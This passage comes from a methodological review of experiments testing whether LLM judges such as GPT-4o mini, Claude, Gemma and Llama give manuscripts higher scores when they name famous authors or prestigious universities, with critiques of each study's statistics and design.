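Evidence from human reviewers provides no clear benchmark for the size of these effects. Howell and colleagues cite a randomized trial at the *American Economic Review* as showing that double-blind review reduced acceptances for authors at top-ranked institutions. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* says the same trial found no evidence that blinding changed the relative ratings of papers from high- and lower-ranked universities.

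### Named and blinded manuscripts

Howell and colleagues also report a larger effect on rejection. The reviewer's rejection rate falls by 1.7 points when the manuscript names an author, a drop that the abstract of *Prestige over merit* gives only as roughly 25% of the average rejection rate. This is the effect of naming any author, so it does not directly show whether Harvard does better than Bridgewater.

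The 1.7-point figure comes from a regression that compares the blinded manuscripts with those attributed to a White man at Harvard or Stanford. Averaged over all the named authors, the drop is 1.5 points, from 8.2% to 6.7%.

Only 500 reviews were of manuscripts with no named author, and 41 of them recommended rejection, compared with the 33 or 34 expected at the rate for named authors. The difference is not statistically significant in a simple test (p = 0.218). That test ignores which paper each review was about, so it may miss a real difference, but seven or eight extra rejections are weak evidence for a headline result. The published prompts for named manuscripts also contain the line "Blinded: FALSE". If the prompts without a name said "Blinded: TRUE", that wording may have affected the recommendations as well as the missing name.

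If the gap is real, it is the opposite of what Huber and colleagues found in human reviewers, who treated a little-known author worse than no author. GPT-4o mini treated an unknown author at Bridgewater or Stanislaus slightly better than no author, and one at Harvard or Stanford better still. Blinding would then remove the half-point difference between universities and raise the rejection rate for all authors.

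### Correcting for many tests

Howell and colleagues tested five outcomes against university, gender and race, in three fields and at two levels of prestige. With that many tests, some will look significant by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, a test of an effect that does not exist has a one in twenty chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one in 65 independent tests of this kind is 1 − 0.95⁶⁵, or about 96%.

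The revised version of the study uses Holm's method to deal with this. The method orders the p-values in a family of k tests from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by k, the next by k − 1, and so on, stopping at the first product above 0.05. Only the results before that point count as significant, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the family at 5% or less.

The first family has 65 tests, one for each combination of field, outcome and author attribute that the data could support. The next table shows the effect of a little-known university in each field.

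| Field | Editor's score | Reviewer's score | Reviewer's rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical (4 papers) | −0.5%, survives | −0.5%, survives | 0.0 points, not significant |
| Biological (3 papers) | −1.1%, survives | −1.1%, fails narrowly | +1.6 points, not significant |
| Social (3 papers) | −1.7%, survives | −0.1%, fails | 0.0 points, not significant |

The editor's lower scores remain significant after the correction in every field, with adjusted p-values far below one in a million. The difference in the reviewer's scores remains significant only in the physical sciences, although biology comes close with an adjusted p-value of 0.058. None of the field-level effects on rejection was significant even before the correction. A few effects of gender and race remain significant. In the social sciences, for example, the editor gave women scores 0.5% lower than men's.

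One result on rejection remains significant after correction for multiple tests. The reviewer rejected women 1.0 percentage point less often than men at Harvard and Stanford, but 0.6 points more often at Bridgewater and Stanislaus. The difference between these gaps is 1.6 points (p = 0.00064). This was the smallest p-value in a family of 20 tests, so Holm's method multiplies it by 20, giving 0.013. The reviewer's quality scores show the same pattern, which also remains significant after correction.

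Howell and colleagues describe this as an added penalty for women at low-prestige institutions, but much of it comes from favourable treatment of women at Harvard and Stanford. Neither of the two gaps between women and men is statistically significant on its own after correction. The published averages imply that replacing a famous university with a little-known one raised women's rejection rate from about 5.9% to 7.2% and slightly lowered men's, from about 6.9% to 6.6%. The half-point average effect of the university on rejection would therefore come entirely from the women.

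Whether this result is significant also depends on how the tests are grouped. Howell and colleagues corrected three families separately, with 65, 40 and 20 tests. If all 125 tests were one family, eight would have smaller p-values than this one, so Holm's method would multiply 0.00064 by 117 and give 0.07, which is no longer significant. That standard is harsh because many of the tests reuse the same data, but it is a reason to wait for a replication before treating the penalty as established. The correction also doesn't address the small number of papers, and most of the reviewer's rejections seem to have come from three of them.

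In their September 2025 abstract, Howell and colleagues stressed the higher risk of rejection for papers with a low-prestige affiliation. Their August 2026 revision emphasizes quality scores instead and calls the effects on rejection "smaller and mostly fragile to correction". The revision also corrects some misleading details. An earlier table listed the university's effect on desk rejection in the physical and social sciences as a precise zero, but those fields had no desk rejections, so the effect could not be estimated. An earlier main table gave the editor's penalty as 1.6%, while the field results in the same version average 1.0%.

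The new emphasis fits the data better, but the revised abstract opens with the effect of showing an author's identity. That result depends on the 500 blinded reviews and is not in any of the three corrected families.

### The invented CVs

To find out why the university matters, Howell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano write academic careers for the same 40 authors at the same four universities. They chose this small model from 2025 because it was cheap. It wrote five profiles for each of 1,600 combinations of name, university and field, 8,000 in all.

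The model first chose where and when the author had earned a doctorate, along with the author's rank, tenure status and number of publications. It then supplied citation figures and the author's average journal impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal). Finally, it invented the publications one by one, each with a journal and a citation count, so that Howell and colleagues could compare averages from this list with the figures the model had given directly.

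The model invented an average of 39 publications per author at Harvard and Stanford, and 15 at the other two universities. When it gave the average number of citations in a paper's first year directly, the figures were 15.0 for Harvard and Stanford and 6.3 for the other two. The averages based on the invented publications were 12.7 and 6.4. The odds of having tenure were about 26 times as high at Harvard and Stanford. According to Howell and colleagues, national statistics show the opposite pattern, with lower tenure rates at prestigious institutions.

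Researchers at Harvard publish more, on average, than staff at a teaching-focused state university, so a model that gave everyone the same CV would be wrong. The tenure result is more informative because the model seems to misrepresent academic careers. It may associate all signs of success with each other, and so have given its more successful authors secure jobs as well.

The prompts weaken even that conclusion. The model received the university's name, a label for its prestige, and an instruction to choose a doctoral university "consistent with the field and prestige level". The second prompt instructed it to base the citation figures partly on institutional prestige. A model that did not itself associate Stanislaus with low output could have produced the same gap by following these instructions. A fairer test would supply only the university's name.

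The same flaw affects the authors' names. Howell and colleagues treat the CVs as evidence that a model can infer gender and race from the invented names. But the prompts stated both for each author, so the model didn't have to infer them.

The CVs don't explain the reviews very well either. GPT-4.1 nano's CVs listed 30 publications for men and 25 for women, and 34 for White authors and 24 for Asian authors. If these differences carried over directly into reviews, women and Asian authors should have fared worse there too. But GPT-4o mini rejected women slightly less often than men overall, and authors with Asian names slightly less often than those with White names. Because the CVs and reviews came from different models, this mismatch does not rule out the explanation for GPT-4o mini. To test it, researchers would need to get both from one model and check whether the universities with the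 weakest CVs also receive the lowest review scores.

### Prestige as evidence and prestige as bias

The word "bias" implies that a reviewer should give the university no weight. Some scientists disagree, and their argument has four premises:

1. A reader cannot check everything that matters about a paper from its text, such as whether the experiments really went as described.
2. Some research groups are more reliable than others.
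3. A university's standing carries some information about the reliability of its groups, beyond what the text reveals.
4. A reader who wants the most accurate estimate of a paper's quality should use all the relevant information.

The reader should therefore give the university some weight. Rosalyn Yalow, a Nobel laureate in medicine, defended a version of this argument in response to Peters and Ceci. In a comment that Garfield quotes, Yalow asked, "How does one know that the data are not fabricated?" Yalow argued that researchers build up a track record when their papers hold up over time, and that competent colleagues are more likely to have vetted work from good institutions before it reaches a journal.

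The philosopher Remco Heesen has given the idea a mathematical form. In the model that Heesen (2017) sets out in *When journal editors play favorites*, an editor cares only about quality but has an imperfect report from a reviewer. If the editor also knows the average quality of the author's work, the best estimate combines the two:

estimate = (1 − w) × reviewer's report + w × author's average

w = reviewer's error variance / (reviewer's error variance + variance among the author's papers)

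Suppose the reviewer gives a paper 7 out of 10, and the two variances are equal, so that w is one half. The estimate is 6.5 if the author's papers average 6, and 5.5 if they average 4. The estimates differ by one point even though the text and the report are the same and the editor has shown no favouritism. The difference disappears if the reviewer makes no errors, because w is then zero and the author's record does not affect the estimate. It also disappears if authors do not differ in average quality.

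Heesen's editor knows particular authors and their work. A university is a cruder guide because it indicates only the average of a large group whose members vary widely. In the experiment by Howell and colleagues, the authors were invented and had no record, so the university was the only such guide the model had.

Howell and colleagues reply that affiliation adds nothing when the text is identical. That is correct for the experimenters, who assigned the universities to the papers at random. But the judge, as in the ICLR test, did not know the assignment was random, and the same text can describe a careful experiment or a botched one. The prompts asked for a score that covered correctness, which a reader often cannot fully check. So the reply works only if the judge can see everything relevant in the text, which contradicts the first premise.

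The other premises are easier to attack. The argument requires the judge's estimates of the universities' quality to be accurate as well as relevant, and the swap test cannot show whether they are. In Heesen's model, a judge should lower its score by w times the true difference in average quality between the universities. If w is 0.1, the editor's 0.8-point penalty would be right for universities whose papers differ by 8 points on average, and too large for any smaller difference. The experiment measures neither w nor the true difference. Testing the judge's estimates would require real papers with their true affiliations and a later measure of quality that doesn't depend on prestige, such as whether other groups could replicate the findings. If the judge predicted the replications better with the affiliations than without them, the affiliations would be useful evidence.

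The existing data allow a rough test of Heesen's argument that an author's identity should help most in laboratory sciences, where readers have to trust that someone did the work as reported. In mathematics and other fields built on abstract argument, careful readers can check the reasoning. The editor's penalties partly fit this argument, since they are smallest in the physical group, which consists of applied mathematics, computer science, engineering and statistics. But the penalty there is still 0.5%, and the reviewer's penalty was larger in that group than in the social sciences. Each field has only three or four papers, so both patterns are weak evidence.

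The track-record argument explains the result for women poorly. If affiliation with Bridgewater or Stanislaus were a sign of less reliable research, men there should also have faced more rejections than men at Harvard and Stanford, but they faced slightly fewer.

A judge that doubts a paper's hidden data may have reason to be less confident in the paper, but not to rate its writing as less clear or its stated method as less sound. In the abstract that Sides quotes in *is peer review broken*, Peters and Ceci report that 16 of 18 referees advised against publishing the resubmitted papers, often because of "serious methodological flaws". The referees may have found the same problems under the original names, so this does not prove that they invented the flaws. GPT-4o mini raised 8.5 problems per review whichever university was named, which looks more like a small general lowering of scores than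 a search for extra faults. Separate scores for clarity, novelty and correctness would be a better test. If a university's name lowered the clarity score as much as the correctness score, that would be a halo effect, since clarity is visible on the page.

Even accurate beliefs can do harm when two people both apply them to the same decision. In the example above, suppose the reviewer has already taken the author's record into account and reports 6.5 for one paper and 5.5 for the other. An editor who mistakes these scores for independent reports and averages them with the authors' records again gets 6.25 and 4.75. The gap has grown from 1 point to 1.5 without any new information. A journal runs this risk if it shows authors' names to both an LLM judge and a human editor. Showing the names only to the editor avoids it, because each piece of information is then counted once.

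Heesen accepts that an editor's knowledge of authors can improve the average quality of what a journal publishes, but still argues for hiding authors' names from editors. Without anonymity, two authors can submit equally good papers and have different chances of acceptance because the editor knows one of them. Heesen calls this an epistemic injustice, meaning that a person receives less credibility than they deserve, and considers it a wrong to the author even when readers benefit. Heesen notes that many people would consider academic affiliation a valid signal of quality, and leans towards calling its use unjust too, but leaves the argument for later work.

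## Famous authors' names on economics papers and scientific abstracts

A famous economist's name gives a model more information than the invented names Howell and colleagues used, because the model's training data probably included a lot of writing by and about that person. Pataranutaporn and colleagues put famous economists' names on economics papers in the second of two experiments. The first used papers without names, and its results make it possible to compare the size of a name's effect with the differences between journals.

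### Scores and journal rank

The first experiment covered 1,220 papers: ten recent articles from each of 100 ranked economics journals, 100 articles from ten unranked open-access journals, and 120 AI-written papers. The journal ranking came from RePEc, an online index of economics research. Each of the four LLM judges read the full text, acting as a reviewer for one of the five most prestigious economics journals, and chose a recommendation from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). Two of the judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, have downloadable weights. The other two were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, though they appear in the study's abstract as Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o.

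All four models gave lower ratings, on average, to papers from lower-ranked journals, but some models were much harsher than others. If a top journal followed Llama's average rating of 5.72, it would accept nearly every paper almost unchanged. GPT-4o mini and Gemma averaged about 3.7, which is between a major and a minor revision.

Memorization of where the papers appeared probably doesn't explain the link between ratings and journal rank, because most of the papers came out after the models were trained. Gemma's ratings also hardly varied with journal rank when it was given only 1% of each paper, about 120 words on average. The link appeared when it was given half the text or all of it. If Gemma had recognized papers from their titles and opening lines, the link should have appeared with the 1% excerpts too.

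The slope still doesn't show that the models measure quality, because journal rank partly reflects prestige. RePEc ranks journals by citation measures such as the impact factor, which are also a crude guide to any single paper's quality. Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge that many articles in top journals receive fewer citations than articles in mid-tier ones.

Removing authors' names does not remove everything associated with them. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLM scores varied with the first author's country even though the models had not received that information. Researchers can test whether an LLM judge's scores track more than the authors' standing by controlling for that standing in the regression. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* controls for authors' schools, earlier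 top publications and editorial posts, whereas Pataranutaporn and colleagues adjusted only for a paper's length and field.

### Names and universities on the same papers

The second experiment swapped the author information on 330 of the papers, three from each journal. Every paper appeared in 27 versions: one with no author information, 20 with only a name, and six with only a university. Ten of the names belonged to leading economists in RePEc's author ranking, five men and five women. A random generator supplied the other ten. Each model rated each version once, for 8,910 ratings per model.

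The table shows how each label changed the rating, in points on the six-point scale, compared with the version without author information. For comparison, the last three rows show how far papers from other journals fell below papers from the top 25.

| | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous man | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Famous woman | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
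| Invented man | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Invented woman | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Harvard | +0.24 | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| London School of Economics (LSE) | +0.15 | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Nanyang Technological, Singapore | +0.03 | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| Cape Town | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Chulalongkorn, Thailand | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
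| Journals ranked 26–50 | −0.30 | −0.42 | −0.40 | −0.13 |
| Journals ranked 76–100 | −0.47 | −0.61 | −0.58 | −0.27 |
| Unranked journals | −1.19 | −1.44 | −1.45 | −1.01 |

In GPT-4o mini, a famous man's name nearly closes the score gap between papers from the bottom and top quarters of the ranked journals. A bottom-quarter paper with the name would score within a tenth of a point of a top-quarter paper with no name. The name closes 86% of the same gap in Llama and 69% in Gemma, but only 4% in Claude. An MIT affiliation closes about half of the gap in GPT-4o mini, two-fifths in Llama, and a fifth in Claude and Gemma.

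Names look powerful in these comparisons partly because the gaps between ranked journals are small. In every model, the drop to unranked journals is at least three times the effect of a famous man's name, so adding a name would not make up the difference for a typical paper from an unranked journal. Llama's figures should also be read with caution because its ratings were already so close to 6 that a name could add little. If its papers without names averaged 5.72 here too, a label could have added at most 0.28 points, and a famous man's name added 0.23.

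Pataranutaporn and colleagues list GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama in their abstract as the models that favour elite universities, but in the introduction they also include Claude. The latest revision, from April 2025, keeps both statements. The regression supports the introduction, since MIT raised the rating in all four models (p < 0.01 for each). They may have left Claude out of the abstract because the same sentence also covers famous men, whom Claude did not favour. In the results section they slightly overstate Harvard's effect by calling it significant in every model, when Claude's is significant only at the lenient 10% level.

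Each effect of a name or university is calculated by subtracting the same 330 ratings of nameless papers, which each model gave only once. If Claude happened to rate the nameless versions a little high, all ten of its effects would be too low. Comparing labels with each other avoids this problem, so it is a better way to compare the models. Papers labelled with the three famous universities scored higher than papers labelled with the other three by an average of 0.16 points in GPT-4o mini, 0.15 in Gemma, 0.12 in Claude and 0.09 in Llama.

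Claude's ratings seem almost unaffected by fame, but they depended more on the university than Llama's did. Its 0.26-point gap between MIT and Chulalongkorn is the widest of the four. But Claude also rated papers slightly higher under Nanyang than under LSE, which doesn't fit a simple preference for prestige. Country may matter here, as it may have in the ICLR swap test, because two of the famous universities are American and the other three are in Asia and Africa.

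### What comes with a famous name

A famous name tells a judge several things at once. It points to a strong record, but also to a man or a woman, a specialist in a particular field and, if the model knows enough about the person, an employee of Harvard or MIT. The measured effect adds all of these together:

measured effect = having a name + fame + remembered university + gender + fit with the paper's field

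Invented names help to separate the effect of a famous name from the effect of having any name. They made almost no difference in Gemma and Llama. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that invented names had no detectable effect, but in their regression, invented names significantly raised GPT-4o mini's scores by about 0.1 points, and invented women's names significantly lowered Claude's by 0.08. Howell and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini gave slightly better verdicts with an unknown author than with none. Subtracting the effect of invented men's names from that of famous men's names leaves 0.39 points in Gemma, 0.31 in GPT-4o mini, 0.20 in Llama and 0.08 in Claude.

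Gender is harder to separate from fame. In every model except Claude, famous women gained significantly less than famous men, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues call a penalty. But the five famous men may be better known than the five famous women. Among the invented names, where fame plays no part, women scored 0.01 to 0.02 points higher than men in those three models. A fairer test would match famous men and women on citations, or on how much each model can report about them.

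The remaining gap between famous and invented names could reflect either fame or being a real economist. The first version of the study, from January 2025, separates these explanations. It used only GPT-4o mini and 30 papers, with three groups of ten names: leading economists, invented people, and real economists from near the bottom of the top quarter of RePEc's ranking. On a scale from 0 to 10 for acceptance at a top-five journal, the leading economists scored 0.30 points above the lower-ranked ones. Invented people scored about the same as the lower-ranked economists, so being a real and fairly successful economist made little or no difference, though GPT-4o mini may not have known who the lower-ranked economists were.

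That version also paired every name with every university. A leading economist appeared at Harvard, at Universiti Malaya and with no affiliation, so the printed university can't explain the 0.30 points, just as it couldn't explain the gap that Huber and colleagues found. The difference could still come from a university that the model already associates with the name. If a model already associates a name with Harvard, printing "Harvard" beneath it should add less to the score than printing it beneath an unknown name. The design allows this test, but the main regression assumes that a university has the same effect for every name.

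Pataranutaporn and colleagues put the same ten famous names on papers in finance, macroeconomics, econometrics and other fields, so many papers carried the name of someone unlikely to have written them. This mismatch may have reduced the effect of the names. Comparing the results for names that matched the paper's field with the results for names that didn't would show by how much.

### When the name is relevant to the question

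Whether a judge should ignore an author's name depends partly on the question. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini predict each paper's citations over ten years, and a leading economist's name raised the prediction by about 18%. Some increase is reasonable, because readers notice famous authors' papers. In the citation forecasts, the name's effect was about 40% as large as the difference between papers from top-five and low-ranked journals. In the acceptance scores, it was only about 9% as large as that difference. The name seems to have had less influence where it was less relevant, but it still had some. There is little reason to trust the forecasts, though, since the three AI-written papers received higher predictions than the articles from top-five journals.

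The acceptance question is also not fully neutral, because it concerns journals whose referees can usually see the author's name. A model that raises its rating for a famous economist may be imitating those referees. Asking the model only whether the paper's evidence supports its conclusions might produce a smaller effect.

A second prompt in the first version listed the standards of a top-five journal and added that papers by well-known authors or from prestigious institutions were "more likely to receive attention and scrutiny". Pataranutaporn and colleagues intended this as an implicit instruction not to favour such papers without a thorough evaluation. The share of favourable verdicts, meaning acceptance or very minor revision, fell from 30% to about 12% for papers from top-five journals and from 8% to 4% for mid-tier papers. A Harvard or MIT affiliation still added about two percentage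 points, which was a larger proportional advantage because favourable verdicts were now about half as common. The prompt is a weak test of whether instructions can remove the effect, because a model could also interpret the sentence as a reason to give famous authors more attention, whereas a plain instruction to ignore the author would be clearer.

### Invented careers on scientific abstracts

*Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) compared famous names with fictional CVs, which can describe a distinguished career without naming anyone in the models' training data. The judges were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released by mid-2024. The abstracts came from computer science, mathematics, economics, physics and quantitative biology.

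For the CV experiments, Llama 3 8B wrote one strong and one weak CV for the first author of each of 500 abstracts. The judges scored each abstract with only the author's name, then with the strong CV, and then with the weak one. The third experiment used another 1,000 abstracts, which the judges scored first with no author and then with a famous researcher from the same broad field named as the author. The judges gave each abstract ten scores from 1 to 5, five for the science, such as the clarity of the results and the strength of the conclusions, and five for the writing and presentation, including grammar and originality.

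Sajeva and Merialdo plot the shifts as heatmaps and compare their sizes in words. The table summarizes their comparisons.

| Model | Weak CV | Strong CV | Famous name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Little or no fall | Moderate rise | Moderate rise |
| Llama 3 70B | Fall | Largest rise | Pronounced rise, except in computer science and economics |
| Mixtral 8×7B | Among the largest falls | Minimal change | Moderate rise |
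| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Among the largest falls | Minimal change | Consistent rise |

Weak CVs produced significant changes most often, followed by famous names, and strong CVs had the smallest effect. Sajeva and Merialdo conclude that the models penalize low standing more reliably than they reward high standing.

The selection of abstracts could produce much of this pattern. Many abstracts already had the maximum score on several criteria and could not score higher, so the detailed analysis uses only part of the sample. It covers the tenth of abstracts with the lowest original scores for strong CVs and famous names, and the tenth with the highest for weak CVs. That leaves about ten abstracts per field in each CV experiment and twenty in the famous-name experiment, with more where scores tied.

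Extreme scores tend to move back towards the average when anything about the prompt changes. Suppose an irrelevant paragraph replaced the CV, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the old ones. If the scores followed a bell curve, the lowest tenth would start about 1.75 standard deviations below the average and rise by (1 − 0.8) × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations. The highest tenth would fall by the same amount. The irrelevant paragraph would therefore appear to help if it were tested on low-scoring abstracts, as the strong CV was, and to hurt if it were tested on high-scoring ones, as the weak CV was. Abstracts that already have the maximum score of 5 on every criterion can only go down, which adds to the apparent harm.

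Sajeva and Merialdo ran each experiment twice with randomness turned off and got identical results. This rules out chance variation between runs of the same prompt, but the added text itself could still have changed the results, as replacing one famous university with another did in the ICLR swap test. A neutral paragraph of the same length as the CV would have provided a baseline. The famous-name experiment similarly needed unknown names, because it compares a famous name only with no name.

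Another reason for caution is that each experiment includes up to 200 comparisons (ten criteria for each of four models in five fields), so about ten could look significant by chance.

Sajeva and Merialdo report that famous names mainly affected scores on particular criteria in computer science, but affected scores more uniformly across criteria in fields such as mathematics and physics. Since half the criteria concern writing and presentation, a uniform rise looks more like a halo effect than a judgment about reliability.

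Sajeva and Merialdo also describe the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, as the most resistant, and suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they hold more information about authors and institutions. That might explain different responses to famous names, but it explains responses to the CVs less well, since the CVs state the author's supposed achievements. Strong CVs also affected Llama 3 8B more than Mixtral or Claude. Llama 3 8B is hard to compare with the other models, though, because it wrote the CVs. Results from two Claude models fit the suggestion better. The small Claude 3.5 Haiku did not favour famous economists, while the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave famous scientists higher scores. But Haiku was given full papers and Sonnet only abstracts, and the scoring scales and control conditions also differed.

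Comparing the strong and weak CVs directly on all 500 abstracts would avoid the selection problem and keep the amount of added text roughly equal. Sajeva and Merialdo have published every raw score, so anyone can make this comparison without rerunning the models.

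## Audits that found little or no effect of reputation

Several studies from 2026 report that who wrote a paper had little or no effect on how LLM judges rated it. These results need as much checking as those that show an effect, because an experiment can miss a real effect if its sample is small, its reputation cue is weak, or its judge gives nearly every paper the same score.

### Planted errors and changed affiliations

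*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Emad Alharbi, August 2026) audits two open-weight models that can read figures as well as text, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Both are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The two models reviewed 165 ICLR 2026 submissions. Based on human scores, 50 were clear rejections, 50 were borderline and 50 were clear acceptances. The other 15 were accepted papers whose original versions Alharbi recovered from the Internet Archive.

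Alharbi removed the author blocks, acknowledgements and reference lists, then made versions of each paper with no authors, with authors at highly ranked computer-science departments, and with authors at invented institutions with modest-sounding names. Each model reviewed every version three times from the text alone and three times with the figures. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

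| Model | No author | High-prestige authors | Low-prestige authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

A judge could also favour famous authors by checking their work less carefully. To test this, Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. Some changed a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results, for example turning a 2.25-fold speed-up into a 2.5-fold one. Others reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a figure. Alharbi used one prompt to request an ordinary review and another to have the model check the abstract against the tables and the claims about figures against the images. An error counted as found only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong.

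The models found 12.1% of the errors with the ordinary prompt and 22.2% with the checking prompt. The odds of finding an error were 1.09 times as high with high-prestige authors as with no author (p = 0.19), and 1.04 times as high with low-prestige authors as with no author (p = 0.49). Neither difference is significant, and there is no sign that a famous affiliation made the models more lenient.

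### The smallest effect the audit could detect

For error detection, an odds ratio of 1.09 with p = 0.19 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.96 to 1.24. The models found about 17% of the errors on average over the two prompts, so a famous affiliation could have lowered that rate by about half a percentage point or raised it by about three. The audit had an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 17% to roughly 20%, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. This is good evidence against a large drop in error detection, although the models missed most errors under every label, so the rate had little room to fall. With the ordinary prompt, neither model found any reversed trends.

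Those p-values apply only to the errors. Alharbi reports no significance test for the scores and no measure of their spread, so the smallest detectable difference has to be estimated:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × s / √n

Here n is the number of papers, and s is the standard deviation across papers of the change in score when the label changes. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. With 165 papers, the smallest detectable difference is 0.22 × s.

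In a similar experiment, Wang, Liu and colleagues (*When AI reviews science*, 2026) changed a prestige cue on 100 ICLR 2025 papers. Their confidence intervals imply that s was between about 0.43 and 0.59. If Alharbi's scores varied as much, Alharbi's audit could reliably detect differences of about 0.09 to 0.13 points. It may have been more sensitive, because it averaged six reviews of each version.

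The gaps between high- and low-prestige authors were 0.06 and 0.05 points, below that limit. If s was 0.5, the 95% interval for Qwen2.5-VL's gap runs from −0.02 to 0.14, so the audit rules out an effect of a quarter of a point but not one of a tenth. In the ICLR 2025 swap test by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the higher-ranked label added roughly 0.07 points on average across nine models. That gap is about the same size, but they called it bias, the opposite of the first audit's conclusion.

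Both of Alharbi's models also gave the highest average to high-prestige authors and the lowest to low-prestige ones. If the labels made no difference, both models would produce this order by chance about once in 36 tries, so the result suggests an effect of prestige but is not strong evidence of one.

The models' scores hardly varied with the quality of the papers either. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8, but the models' text-only averages stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. Because quality moved the models' scores by at most 0.2 points, a label effect of 0.06 would be almost a third as large as the effect of quality.

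### Finance papers and later publication

In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (October 2026), Hai Lu, Yichen Luo and Luping Yu tested whether GPT-4o's scores predicted publication after accounting for the standing of each paper's authors. GPT-4o refereed 276 papers presented at finance meetings of the American Finance Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research in 2024. It read the conference versions with the names, affiliations and acknowledgements visible and the names unchanged. It gave each paper an overall score from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged over four runs.

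Within two years, 18 of the papers (6.5%) had appeared in one of the top three finance journals. A paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in one, an increase of 2.9 percentage points. The 44% estimate is imprecise because so few papers were published, with a 95% interval from roughly 5% to 84%. It controls for the authors' standing, measured by a post at a top-twenty finance school, earlier articles in the same journals and recent editorial work for them.

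Lu and colleagues conclude that authorship does not explain the score's information. Their regression supports this, but it does not show that GPT-4o ignored the names. The 44% result is compatible with either no prestige bias or a large one, because controlling for prestige removes the middle term from the earlier model of a score as quality + b × prestige + noise, however large b is. If GPT-4o had added five points to every paper from a top-twenty school, the regression would have attributed those points to the school, and the estimated value of each remaining point would have stayed the same.

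Lu and colleagues also tested whether the score predicted publication better for some groups of authors than for others, and found no difference significant even at the 10% level. This test, too, measures how informative the score is, not whether names raise it. It also had little power. The score's coefficient was 0.69 for papers without an editor among the authors and about 0.09 for papers with one, and even that difference was not significant.

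They also argue that the score could not have gained its predictive power by tracking the measures of standing, because none of those measures predicted publication in this sample. But a conference committee had already selected the papers. In 82% of them, at least one author had published in a top-three journal, and only 30 papers came entirely from early-career researchers.

Selection can also hide how well standing predicts quality. Suppose a committee adds one point for a well-known author and accepts any paper that reaches 8. A well-known author then needs only a paper worth 7. The accepted papers by unknown authors may be as good as the others or better, even if well-known authors write better papers on average. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which standing did predict publication among finance working papers in general. Their own estimates are also too imprecise to show that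 standing doesn't matter here. The 95% interval for a top-twenty school runs from less than half the odds of publication to about three times the odds.

In the study's check of GPT-4o's memory, adding the authors' names to the title raised the share of papers it called published or accepted from 3.6% to 10.1%. These claims were no more common for papers that were later published, so they look like guesses prompted by the names. The papers it called published when given the authors had also received scores 0.41 standard deviations higher in the refereeing sessions. Well-known names may have raised both the scores and the number of these guesses, or well-known authors may have written better papers. Swapping the names on the same PDFs would distinguish these explanations.

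*ReviewGuard* (2026) removed names, affiliations and email addresses from 1,000 papers before a specialised review model rated them. The rank correlation used to evaluate the ratings fell only from 0.776 to 0.768. Author information therefore contributed little to the model's overall performance, but a correlation can stay almost the same while individual papers move up or down the ranking.

### Transplantation papers

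In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five open models assign 200 published papers on organ transplantation to journal quartiles, with quartile 1 being the top quarter of journals. Each model assessed each paper with no affiliation, with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) listed as the affiliation, and with the Walter Reed Army Institute, which came last in the citation ranking they used.

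No model showed a statistically significant association between affiliation and quartile. The p-values were 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.63 for Mistral 7B, 0.87 for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B, 0.08 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.054 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The abstract contradicts itself, stating both that no model demonstrated affiliation bias and that Gemma and Qwen "were substantially biased".

The detailed counts don't support the claim of substantial bias. Gemma's low p-value comes mainly from the version with no affiliation, which Gemma put in the bottom quartile 19 times, compared with 7 for NIH and 8 for Walter Reed. About 70% of Qwen's test statistic comes from 11 of its 600 decisions, in quartiles it almost never used. The chi-square test is unreliable with such small counts.

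The same counts do lean slightly towards the more prestigious institution. The next table shows how many of the 200 papers each model placed in the top two quartiles.

| Model | No affiliation | Walter Reed | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 185 | 185 | 187 |
| Mistral 7B | 155 | 163 | 167 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24 | 24 | 27 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 76 | 82 | 84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57 | 61 | 71 |

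All five models placed more papers in the top half under NIH than under Walter Reed, by an average of 2.1 percentage points. A rough 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 5.6 points, so the difference could easily be chance, but the experiment also could not rule out a small effect. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier test of GPT-3.5 that found a gap of 1.7 points in acceptance rates between higher- and lower-ranked affiliations. For Qwen alone, an unpaired comparison of the two labels would reliably detect only gaps of at least about 13 points.

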